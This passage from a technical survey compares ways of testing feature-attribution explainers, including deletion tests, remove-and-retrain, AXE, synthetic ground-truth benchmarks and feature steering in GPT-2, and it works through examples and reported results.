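Published rankings of explainers also change with the replacement. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed deletion scores for more than 15 explainers on one image classifier and over 2,000 photographs, varying only the replacement. They tried added noise, single values such as zero and the mean, local operations such as shuffling, and filters that keep part of an image's frequency content. The ranking changed so much that they consider deletion unreliable for comparing explainers, and they found the same instability in a classifier with a different architecture.

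Blücher and colleagues compared three explainers: Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. In the deletion test, which removes the most important features first, Integrated Gradients ranked first when they filled the gaps with content from random training images, but last when a diffusion model (an image generator) filled the gaps to match their surroundings. When they removed the least important features first, Integrated Gradients ranked last with training images and first with the diffusion model.

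They also measured how much each design choice shifts the average curve for random orders, which involves no explainer. The replacement had the largest effect, with a typical variation of 0.188 in the probability of the original class, followed by the number of patches (0.074), the model (0.055) and the shape of the patches (0.037). The replacement is therefore the best setting to vary if only one can be varied.

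This instability appears even in a linear model. Take the score $2x_1 + 5x_2$ at $x_1 = 10$, $x_2 = 1$. Replacing a feature with zero changes the score by its weight times its value, which is 20 for the first feature and 5 for the second. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by half the weight on average, which is 1 for the first and 2.5 for the second. Picard and colleagues prove more generally that the choice of replacement affects which methods score best on a linear model. Integrated Gradients and single removal are among the methods with the best possible deletion score when the replacement is zero, whereas the plain gradient is among the best when the tester adds uniform noise.

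### When the altered input is strange

A score can also fall because the altered input is unlike anything the model has learned to handle. If a classifier fails on a photograph after scattered pixels are replaced with black dots, the cause may be the missing pixels or the dots themselves. The lower score doesn't show which, so an explainer can be rated too highly if removing the features it selects happens to produce inputs the model handles badly.

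*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used random masking to expose this effect. Three of the explainers it compared selected isolated pixels, much as random masking does, while three others selected pixels that touched one another. Isolated gaps lower the score partly through their pattern, so an explainer with scattered attributions has an advantage unrelated to whether it finds the right evidence. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports a related result even though it filled the gaps by inpainting, which avoids visible artefacts. With Integrated Gradients, the score fell very fast at first and then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, which are inputs that a model gets wrong after small changes, and notes that two other explainers did not encounter them.

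Comparison with random rankings helps, but it doesn't fully separate the two causes. Random pixels are scattered, so removing them may produce stranger images than removing one solid region selected by an explainer. A fairer control would keep the number and shape of the removed regions and change only their positions.

Insertion has a less obvious form of the problem. An insertion curve begins with an image made entirely of replacement values, and in the experiments by Picard and colleagues, the test accumulated 80% of its score while the images were still far from the normal data. Deletion accumulated 80% of its score on images still close to normal. Insertion's rankings were much more stable than deletion's, but they may reflect how quickly each explainer restores an image that the network can recognise, rather than which pixels the network used to classify the original.

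Hase, Xie and Bansal discussed this problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). In Picard and colleagues' summary of their argument, a model's output for an input with missing features depends partly on the model's built-in tendencies and random initial weights, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect. Hase and colleagues' remedy was to include masked inputs in training. Incomplete inputs are then familiar to the model, so a fall in the score is better evidence that the missing features mattered.

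The remedy requires a lot of computation, as Blücher and colleagues point out. It also produces a different model, so testing that model doesn't validate attributions for the one a bank already uses. The remedy suits a developer who plans for explanation before training and then deploys the mask-trained model.

Ordinary training can have some of the same effect. Blücher and colleagues compared a standard classifier with one that had the same architecture but was trained on heavily altered images. When flat patches covered most of a photograph, only the second classifier still recognised the correct class. Whether an input is off-distribution for a removal test therefore depends on the model as well as on how the input looks to us.

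Much of the work since 2021 has looked for better replacements. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) fills each missing pixel with a noisy linear estimate based on its neighbours. With this method, the rankings from removing the most important pixels first agreed better with those from removing the least important first. Picard and colleagues require a good replacement to remove information and keep the image close to normal data. None of the existing replacements they tested did both, and those that removed more information tended to produce images further from normal data. An inpainting model did not solve the problem either. The classifier still confidently predicted a class for many images made up entirely of replacement values, so these images were not neutral.

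Their own replacement is an image generated for each network so that the features in the network's second-to-last layer are all zero. It improves the trade-off but doesn't remove it. Because each network has a different replacement, deletion scores are also harder to compare between networks.

Some researchers accept imperfect replacements and look for a score that depends less on them. Blücher and colleagues report that symmetric relevance gain gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing features. Picard and colleagues tried it with more explainers and a broader range of replacements and found that the rankings were not entirely consistent. Testers can still use the measure, but they should report results for several replacements. Other researchers retrain the model after removing the features. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues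 describe distribution shift as a major concern about tests that alter inputs without retraining.

### Removing words from a language model's input

Deleting words from a prompt often leaves an ungrammatical fragment. A softer test removes words at random, with probabilities set by the attribution, and measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change. If a word has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, soft sufficiency keeps the vector that represents it with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. This usually keeps high-scoring words, so a smaller change gives a better score. Soft comprehensiveness usually removes those words instead, and a larger change is better. Both measures divide the change by the one caused by blanking the whole input.

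Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this design. An explainer with higher scores overall keeps more words, so it can do better on sufficiency without having found the right ones. These are some of their results for the original test, using Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews:

| Explainer | Average words kept | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
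|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second. Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with the model's attention weights, came first and kept far more words than the other non-random explainers.

Their correction makes every explainer keep the same expected share of the words. For a target share $\pi$, they raise each score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

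$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi ,$$

where $m$ is the number of words or word pieces. This changes how concentrated the scores are but preserves their order. They repeat the test for 19 values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, average 15 random maskings at each, and report the area under the resulting curve. They ran the corrected test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with three classification datasets and two that ask for free text.

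For sufficiency, every explainer now beat random scores on average. On Llama, random scores averaged 0.427 and the explainers averaged between 0.459 and 0.505. No explainer was clearly best across the two models. The comprehensiveness results were much weaker. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models, 0.919 on Llama and 0.520 on Mistral, but random scores reached 0.779 and 0.499. On Llama, three established explainers did worse than random scores, including Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of setting a word's internal representation to zero.

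Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama depends on a single dataset, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Dividing by the effect of a blank input makes scores much larger on BoolQ (up to 2.4) than on the other datasets (below 0.9), so BoolQ dominates the average. Without it, Value Zeroing and raw attention both average 0.57 and Grad-ELLM averages 0.55. Huang and Chan also used the same measure to choose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses for each model and dataset, so the comparison is not a held-out test of their method.

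The correction is sound because it removes an advantage unrelated to which words an explainer selected. But it doesn't solve the off-distribution problem. Huang and Chan acknowledge that a prompt with some of its word vectors set to zero may still differ from natural text. They also found that explainers beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about a half. They could not tell whether the explainers had ranked the top words badly or the model needed more context to do the task.

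They also ran ordinary deletion on the three classification datasets, removing 5% of the words at a time and recording how often the predicted label changed. Value Zeroing had the best average on Llama in this test, although it had done worse than random on soft comprehensiveness. Someone choosing an explainer for a language model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about Value Zeroing from two tests that both measure the effect of removing important words.

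### Steering features inside the model

The features in an attribution can also be internal to the model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a language model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. A tester can turn one of these features off, or turn it up to steer the model, and observe what the model does. Zero is a more natural replacement value for these features than for the pixels in a photograph, because most of the features are already at zero most of the time.

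Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied this test to the language model GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from the features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They then used SHAP and other explainers to attribute the classifiers' outputs to the features. For the causal test, they increased the activity of 116 features, one at a time, and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They scaled each increase to the feature's usual level of activity and compared the result with a run that used the autoencoder but left the features unchanged.

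They scored importance and direction separately. For importance, they correlated the size of each attribution with the size of the change in GPT-2's preference. SHAP's correlations were 0.256 for the linear classifier and 0.279 for the neural network. For direction, they kept the signs, and the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, neither distinguishable from zero. SHAP was therefore moderately informative about which features would affect GPT-2, but did not reliably predict whether increasing a feature would make the output more positive or more negative.

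Even the importance result is fragile. It passed a correction for multiple tests when the researchers used all 116 features, but when they drew 20 features at random ten times, none of the individual correlations passed a correction across all the draws. This suggests weak evidence more than the absence of an effect, because samples of 20 are too small to detect a correlation of this size reliably, and the ten draws still averaged 0.264 for the linear classifier. The result also depended on where they intervened. The attributions described only the last word position, and when the researchers steered every position instead, SHAP's correlation for the neural network fell to 0.210 and no longer passed the correction.

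The direction result is weaker evidence about SHAP than it seems, because of how Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the attributions. For the linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP value equals its weight times the difference between its mean in the 2,000 test sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from random splits of the same dataset, so this difference is mostly sampling error and is about as likely to be negative as positive. The average SHAP value therefore largely loses the sign of the weight. The raw weights had a directional correlation of 0.410. SHAP values for individual sentences also did better than the averages when they switched off features that were active in each sentence, but the directional correlations were still only 0.144 and 0.094.

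The attributions and the test also concern different models, since SHAP explains the classifier and steering changes GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this deliberately, because they wanted to know whether the features matter to the language model. But SHAP is exact for a linear classifier, so a low correlation in that case doesn't mean that SHAP misdescribed the classifier. The classifier may rely on features that have little effect on GPT-2's choice between two particular words.

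Agreement between explainers was a poor guide to these effects. For the neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but each correlated much less with the changes in GPT-2. A developer who wants to steer a model by its internal features would therefore learn more from a small steering experiment than from checking whether a second explainer gives the same ranking.

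## Testing with retrained models and real data

A tester can avoid the off-distribution problem by training a new model on the altered inputs, or by leaving the inputs unchanged and checking whether the top-ranked features predict the model's output across real records.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It assesses an explainer over a whole dataset rather than one attribution:

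1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked share of pixels, say 10%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Train five such models and average their accuracy. Repeat for larger shares, up to 90%.
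5. Do the same with random rankings. The further accuracy falls below the random result, the better the explainer.

The case for retraining rests on an experiment in which Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from the altered images being unlike those it was trained on.

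In the main experiment, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that passes back only positive signals) did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from several noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single gradient. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

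Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that these results are hard to interpret because the retrained model is not the model that the attributions explain. They argue that if accuracy drops, the original model very likely used the removed features. If it doesn't drop, the features may have been useless, or others may contain the same information. They suggest testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should fall sharply once the last feature in a redundant group is removed.

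Their check on artificial data shows how far the two models can differ. They generated 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label, and deliberately ranked the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed. Under ROAR, it did not fall until all twelve had been removed, which they take as proof that ROAR detects a bad ranking. But their formula adds the same random disturbance, in different amounts, to all 16 features, so a linear model fitted to them uses the twelve to cancel the disturbance in the four. The twelve are suppressors, like age in the blood-pressure example. The original model depends on them, so the test without retraining was right about that model. Accuracy held up under ROAR because a new model can cancel the disturbance with the four remaining features alone.

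### The sign problem

Cai and colleagues investigated why explainers with good theoretical support score so poorly on ROAR. They found that ROAR assumes a good explainer will identify everything useful for the task, so a model retrained without those features has nothing to learn from. Redundant features and features with negative attributions both violate this assumption.

Suppose a striped tail appears in 70 photographs of lemurs and 30 of cats. The classifier treats it as evidence for a lemur, so its attribution is positive in the lemur photographs and negative in the cat photographs. Removing the highest-ranked pixels deletes the tail from the lemurs but leaves it on the cats. The share of tails that belong to cats rises from 30% to 100%. The retrained model learns this pattern and stays accurate, so correct signs give the explainer a poor score.

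Cai and colleagues' proof that such leftover features become more informative relies on an approximation that can fail. For example, if the tail appeared on almost every lemur and hardly any cats, its absence would be useful evidence for a cat. Removal would destroy that evidence and leave few tails to learn from. The problem is still likely to be common, because classes often share features.

Negative attributions on the object aren't necessarily mistakes either. If a feature raises the score for "cat" by 1 and the score for every other class by 2, it lowers the probability of "cat".

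One remedy is to rank features by the size of their attributions and ignore the sign. This doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, so Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test. They keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain the model, and higher accuracy then indicates a better explanation. An explainer can therefore do well without finding every useful feature, as long as it finds enough of them.

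They compared the two tests on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL10 (both small photographs). The table gives the percentage accuracy after they removed 90% of the pixels and retrained, as reported in the extended version of their paper.

| Test | Dataset | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove top 90% (lower is better) | MNIST | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
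| | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| | STL10 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| Keep top 10% (higher is better) | MNIST | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| | STL10 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

Under ROAR, all three explainers do worse than random rankings, and Integrated Gradients is the worst of them on MNIST but the best on STL10. When the test keeps the top features instead of removing them, every explainer at least matches random rankings, and Integrated Gradients comes first each time. Cai and colleagues had expected this order on theoretical grounds and take it as support for the new test.

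The support is weaker than it looks, partly because they use the same values for the Integrated Gradients baseline and for the replacements. Picard and colleagues showed that such a match can favour the method. A high score for keeping the top pixels also doesn't mean that those pixels matter most. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on SmoothGrad's top tenth of pixels reaches 83.5% accuracy, slightly less than the 84.2% reached by one trained on the bottom tenth.

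In the extended version, Cai and colleagues suggest comparing the results of the two tests. For a good explainer, keeping the top features should give higher accuracy than keeping the bottom ones. Integrated Gradients passes on all three datasets, with accuracy gaps of 2.0, 4.3 and 11.3 points. The gradient and SmoothGrad pass only on MNIST, where SmoothGrad does better than Integrated Gradients by this measure, with a gap of 8.0 points.

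### The cost of retraining

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 explainers at five levels of removal on three datasets, training five models for each combination, or 1,350 networks in total. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels with three repeats, or 120 networks, and still left out ImageNet because of the number of retrainings. Retraining also requires attributions for the whole training set, whereas a deletion test requires them only for the inputs being tested.

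Cai and colleagues speed up retraining by starting from the explained model and adjusting only its last layer, the classification head. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also keeps the test closer to the original model, because the earlier layers don't change. But if those layers discard a redundant feature, adjusting the head cannot recover it.

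They used this method, which takes less compute, to test explainers on two ImageNet classifiers. They scored each explainer by the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the top features and one for removing the features with the largest absolute attributions. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but only 3.3 on Swin-T, a transformer. A version that adds noise along the integration path scored about 30 on both.

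They conclude that Integrated Gradients fails on Swin-T and suggest that opposing effects may cancel along the method's straight path. For $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features zero attribution, although changing either alone would change the output. The experiment doesn't establish that such cancellation happened in Swin-T. They also point to high attributions in parts of the photographs that look uninformative, which is a judgement of plausibility.

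### Blurred attributions score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring attributions can improve their ROAR results, even though blurring adds no information about the model. Blurring uses only the attribution map, and by the data processing inequality, processing a signal cannot increase the information it contains about its source.

They prove with a two-feature example that an attribution can lose all its information about the model and still score better under ROAR. In the example, the label equals the first feature, and the second is irrelevant noise. Half of all models rely on the first feature and half on the second. If the attribution always highlights the feature the model relies on, removing that feature hides the label only half the time. An attribution that always highlights the first feature carries no information about the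 model, but removing the highlighted feature hides the label every time.

In their experiments on three image datasets, blurring lowered the retrained model's accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as a better ROAR result. Many of the differences were small, and the results for one method, Grad-CAM, were inconclusive. Blurring also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant of ROAR that changes how the tester removes pixels.

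The likely reason is that blurring makes the removed pixels clump together, and a network can recover less from the edges of one large hole than from the surroundings of many small ones. Song and colleagues measured this effect on photographs of birds, without using any explainer. When they removed half of each image and retrained, accuracy was 71% if the removed pixels were chosen at random and 28% if they formed a single random rectangle. An explainer can therefore score better than random pixels merely by producing compact regions, so retraining needs the shape-matched random control as much as deletion does.

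### AXE: predicting the output from real records

Rawal and colleagues avoid both altered inputs and retraining of the explained model. Their test, which ranked the four explanations of the diabetes prediction, is called AXE (short for ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation). It follows three principles:

1. **Local contextualisation.** The best explanation may differ from one input to another, so a test should not always prefer the same one.
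2. **Model relativism.** The best explanation may also differ from one model to another, even for the same input.
3. **On-manifold evaluation.** If a model changes only on inputs unlike the real data, the quality of an explanation for a real input should not change.

They justify the third principle partly by arguing that tests based on altered inputs favour explainers that make the same alterations. If a test adds Gaussian noise to an input and measures squared error, the attribution with the best score is a form of LIME. As the noise shrinks, the best attribution becomes the gradient. If the test instead switches features on and off with the weights that SHAP uses, the best attribution is SHAP's. A high score may then show only that the explainer and the test make the same assumptions.

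AXE works on records that already exist and on the model's predictions for them:

1. For a record $x$, select the $n$ features whose attributions are largest in size, ignoring the sign.
2. Delete all other columns from the dataset.
3. Find the $k$ records closest to $x$ in the columns that remain.
4. Predict the model's output for $x$ from its outputs for those neighbours. The true labels play no part.
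5. Repeat for every record, using the features that its own explanation selects, and report how often the prediction is correct.

A tester who doesn't want to choose $n$ can repeat this for every $n$ and take the area under the curve. She should also exclude $x$ from its own neighbours, which the published algorithm doesn't specify. With $k = 1$, $x$ could otherwise be used to predict itself.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate the idea with two features and four clusters of points, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 when the first feature is positive and 0 otherwise. For the point (2, 2), an explanation that ranks the first feature highest scores about 1, because the point's neighbours in that feature all have the same output. An explanation that ranks the second feature highest scores about 0.5. Prediction gap, which adds noise to the top-ranked feature,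 gives both explanations a score of 0 until the noise is wide enough to cross the boundary. Noise that wide also moves more of the altered points outside the clusters.

### Misleading models and similar models

Some explainers rely on perturbing inputs, and a developer can mislead them by building a model that behaves differently on real and altered inputs. Rawal and colleagues tested whether AXE can detect the misleading explanations. They used ten models trained on data about credit, reoffending and crime, each of which based its decisions about real inputs on a protected attribute such as race or sex. For each model, they wrote some explanations that ranked the protected attribute first and others that put an innocent-looking decoy first.

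AXE gave the correct explanations a higher average score for all ten models. Prediction gap on important features failed to do so for three models, and prediction gap on unimportant features failed for seven, including two ties with a decoy. Unlike AXE, prediction gap on important features also gave higher scores to explanations that named neither the protected attribute nor a decoy than to the correct ones, for two of the models where it had succeeded.

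This is strong evidence that AXE can resist tampering on unrealistic inputs, but the task was favourable because the protected attribute alone recovered at least 95% of the model's decisions, while the decoys recovered 68% to 77%. A decoy that closely matched race, such as neighbourhood, would have been harder to distinguish from it, and auditors often encounter such proxies.

In a second experiment, on standard tabular datasets, the two prediction-gap measures gave random attributions particularly high rankings. AXE's scores were broadly similar with one, three, five or nine neighbours.

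In January 2026, Rawal and colleagues applied the three principles to Rashomon sets, the groups of models that make similar predictions. They want explanations to differ when two models reach the same predictions in different ways, and to agree when the models differ only on unrealistic inputs. Someone choosing between equally accurate models could then reject one that relies on a protected attribute. They support this use with the same ten-model experiment, which compares several explanations of one model at a time and so doesn't directly test whether AXE can distinguish between two models.

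### A feature and its exact copy

Suppose the bank's file records past delinquency twice, as C from its own accounts and as C′ from a credit bureau, and the two entries always match. The credit model uses C and ignores C′. One attribution correctly gives 3 to C and 0 to C′, and another swaps the two numbers.

AXE gives both attributions the same score for every $n$ and $k$. The two columns are identical, so exchanging them changes no distance between records and therefore no neighbour or prediction. When ROAR removes C and retrains the model, the new model can use C′ instead without losing accuracy, so the correct attribution appears to highlight a useless feature.

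| Test | C ranked first (used by the model) | C′ ranked first (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to 0 and keep the model | Score falls by 3 | Score does not change |
| Remove the feature and retrain | Accuracy does not change | Accuracy does not change |
| AXE | Same score | Same score |

A feature the model ignores can even score higher under AXE than the features it uses. For example, a simpler model might refuse only applicants who have both a short history and high utilisation, with all four combinations of these factors equally common. Staff also flag exactly those applicants for manual review, but the model ignores the flag. The model refuses half of the people who share a refused applicant's short history, half of those who share her high utilisation, and everyone who shares her flag. With $n = 1$, AXE therefore gives a higher score to an attribution that names the flag than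 to one that names either factor.

A feature's predictiveness is thus evidence that it carries information about the output, but not that the model uses it. Tests on real records alone cannot show whether the model uses C or C′, because the two never differ in those records. Finding out would require records in which they differ, which the third principle excludes from the evaluation.

Neither AXE paper discusses copied or correlated features, though their stated aim suggests a defence. Rawal and colleagues want explanations that help people predict a model's behaviour, and C and C′ serve that purpose equally well as long as they continue to agree. But the 2026 paper also claims that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes, and the copy is a counterexample. AXE calculates its score from the records, the predictions and the explanation, so any given explanation must score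 the same for a model that uses C and a model that uses C′ if their predictions are identical.

The difference would matter to an applicant who found a mistake in her credit bureau records. An attribution with a perfect AXE result might lead her to correct C′ first, but doing so would not lower her score.

### Which test to use

Altering inputs is the best starting point for testing claims about what a model does with its inputs, since it is the only one of the three tests that distinguishes C from C′. An applicant checking her file and an auditor asking whether a model uses sex both need this kind of test. The result is most convincing when the altered records could plausibly occur or when training included inputs with missing features. If the developer may have tampered with the model, the auditor should also use AXE. If a protected attribute predicts the decisions well but altering it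 has no effect, the reason could be an innocent correlation or tampering. The auditor would need to examine the model itself to find out which.

Retraining suits a developer who wants to know what a new model could do without certain features, perhaps because they are expensive to collect. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the new model differs from the old one, and redundant features can be dropped. Someone who uses retraining to compare explainers should test both the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked features and include random regions of matching shape. If the aim is to learn about the existing model, they should adjust only the classification head.

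AXE is the natural choice for people who want to anticipate a model's decisions on ordinary cases. It is also practical for an outside auditor who has a record of past decisions and their explanations but cannot query the model. Before taking a high score as evidence that the model uses the top-ranked features, the auditor should check whether other columns predict them. If they do, the score supports the whole group of related features, and finding out which ones the model uses would require testing it on altered inputs.

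## Checking attributions and metrics where the answer is known

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a bank's neural network, but a tester can build another model for which she knows at least part of the answer, run her explainer on it and count the mistakes. She can also use that model to check whether a metric scores a good attribution higher than a bad one. The value of either result depends on how she obtained the reference answer and how closely her model resembles the bank's.

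### Models made of separate terms

The credit model's score is a sum of three terms, so we know what each term contributes for the refused applicant: 4 from short history and high utilisation together, 3 from delinquency and 2.5 from inquiries. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) proposed using such sums as test models. Each term can be arbitrarily complicated and involve several features.

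An explainer normally gives one number per feature, so its output may not correspond to the model's terms. Carmichael and Scheirer's algorithm, MatchEffects, links each term to the features it uses, groups everything that is linked, and compares the total attribution in each group with the total of its terms. For the applicant, it compares the sum of the attributions to A and B with 4. The Shapley vector matches exactly, while single removal gives a total of 8. But a vector with 10 for A and −6 for B would also match, so the reference doesn't determine how an explainer should divide an interaction. If one term used all four factors, any attribution with the right total would match perfectly. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that most deep networks contain such terms, so they also report how finely the matching separates the features. This figure is 0.83 for the credit model and would be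 0.25 if a single term used all four factors.

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tested five explainers on 2,000 generated formulas and on additive models trained on real data. SHAP did best overall, but all five became less accurate as the formulas gained features and interactions. The table gives some of the errors for additive neural networks, measured by cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction. For comparison, when single removal counts the applicant's joint term twice, the distance is 0.05.

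| Data | SHAP | LIME | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.328 |
| FICO (home-equity credit) | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.761 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.660 |

SHAP's lead partly follows from the choice of reference. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values of its terms, so if SHAP fills in absent features independently, its total for each group equals the group's true contribution minus that contribution's average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing. In principle, an exact SHAP calculation would make no errors on any of these models, however many interactions they had. SHAP's errors here therefore measure how well it approximates Shapley values, not whether Shapley values are the right answer. The choice of reference also explains why SHAPR,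 which fills in absent features with values that fit the rest of the record, did worse than ordinary SHAP, a result that surprised Carmichael and Scheirer. SHAPR shares credit among correlated features, which the reference doesn't do.

Rawal and colleagues, who devised AXE, object to the common practice of using a linear model's coefficients as the reference for every input, since the best local explanation may vary. They are right when the attribution is meant to measure each feature's contribution to the score. For the score $2x_1 + 5x_2$, the coefficients always rank $x_2$ first, but contributions measured from a baseline of zero rank $x_1$ first at (10, 1) and $x_2$ first at (1, 1). Linear test models are still useful here if the reference is each coefficient multiplied by the feature's difference from its baseline value. The coefficients themselves are the right reference for someone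 who wants to know how much the score changes per unit of each feature, because in a linear model that amount is the same for every input.

### Planted evidence

Testers can also generate data in which they know where the relevant information is. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places one of six kinds of geometric shape on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* books and trains a classifier to name the shape. The scene doesn't predict the class, so the paper treats any attribution to it as an error. For time series, *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that adds a short class-defining pattern to a background signal, records its position and measures how well an attribution locates it.

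These references describe the data, but the network may not use all the evidence in it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label from those that influence the model's output. If a network recognises a triangle by one corner, an explainer that highlights only that corner is correct. Attribution outside the triangle is better evidence of a mistake than missing attribution inside it, but a network may also use the background to cancel unwanted variation, as it does with suppressors. The tester can check this by changing the background and seeing whether the output changes.

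A similar problem affects *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which tests explainers on synthetic records with 20 features, most of them noise. It calculates the reference from the function that generated the labels, but the explainers describe a neural network trained on those labels. An explainer is therefore scored as less accurate when it faithfully describes the network's errors. For the non-linear datasets, the reference is the input multiplied by the gradient, which favours gradient methods such as the paper's own, a filter for gradient attributions.

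In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) make image mosaics by arranging ordinary photographs in a grid, two of a target class and two of other classes. They then measure how much of the positive attribution for the target class falls on its own photographs. They assume that most of the evidence for a class is in photographs of that class, which can be false if, say, the grass behind a cat counts as evidence for a dog. They also describe a variant by Rao and colleagues in which each photograph has its own classification head, with no access to the other photographs. Attribution to another photograph is then certainly a mistake, but few deployed classifiers are built this way.

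Some published references are themselves explanations. *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* (Islam, Weber and colleagues, 2025) evaluates SHAP and LIME on predictions of flight delays. Its reference multiplies each feature by a weight taken from the model, then rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction. This reference can be wrong when features interact. Suppose the weights for the credit model are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, and a customer has only a short history and a past delinquency. Her score is 3, all of it from the delinquency, but the rescaled reference gives 1.2 to short history and 1.8 to delinquency. Islam and colleagues support their reference with a feature-deletion study, so it ultimately depends on a proxy test.

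### References made by altering the input

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take their references from the model's behaviour. They build on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds that Hesse and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body, and the combination determines its species. Removing a part reveals the background behind it, and the resulting fall in the model's score is that part's reference importance. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images stay within the training distribution.

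Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the method to black-and-white silhouettes, time series that trace their outlines, and tables. They conclude that no explainer was consistently accurate across all three. On silhouettes, the best method depended on the metric. LIME had the lowest overlap with the reference, at 0.293 out of 1, compared with 0.380 for Integrated Gradients. But LIME was best at separating important regions from random ones, scoring 0.932, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.510, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to LIME's use of image segments, which keeps most of its attribution off the background.

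The results for tabular data are weaker evidence about the explainers than they appear to be. The reference for a feature is the change in output when its value drops by one step, which is a hundredth of the feature's range. This is almost the definition of a gradient, so the gradient's score of 0.980 is expected. The other explainers scored between 0.560 and 0.784, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP measure changes from a baseline, so their lower scores may only reflect that difference.

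Removing whole parts also favours one interpretation of importance. On the credit model, this procedure would use single removal as the reference, and even an exactly computed Shapley vector would have an overlap of only 0.83 with it.

### Words that should not matter

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, wanted a test on a real task with a nontrivial network. They used a network that predicts ratings from beer reviews in two stages. A selector picks some of the words, and a predictor receives only those words. The omitted words might still affect the prediction, because the selector's choices could encode information about them. For instance, the selector might pick "very" only when "good" follows, so that "very" alone indicates a positive review.

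To exclude such cases, they ran the selector again on the selected words alone and kept a review only if the selector chose all of them again. They also required each review to have at least one selected word whose removal changed the rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An explainer makes an error if it ranks an unselected word above one of these clearly relevant words.

| Aspect of the beer | Explainer | Top word was unselected | At least one ranking error |
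|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | LIME | 4.2% | 24.4% |
| | SHAP | 4.7% | 16.8% |
| | L2X | 6.6% | 28.9% |
| Aroma | LIME | 14.8% | 32.1% |
| | SHAP | 4.2% | 13.5% |
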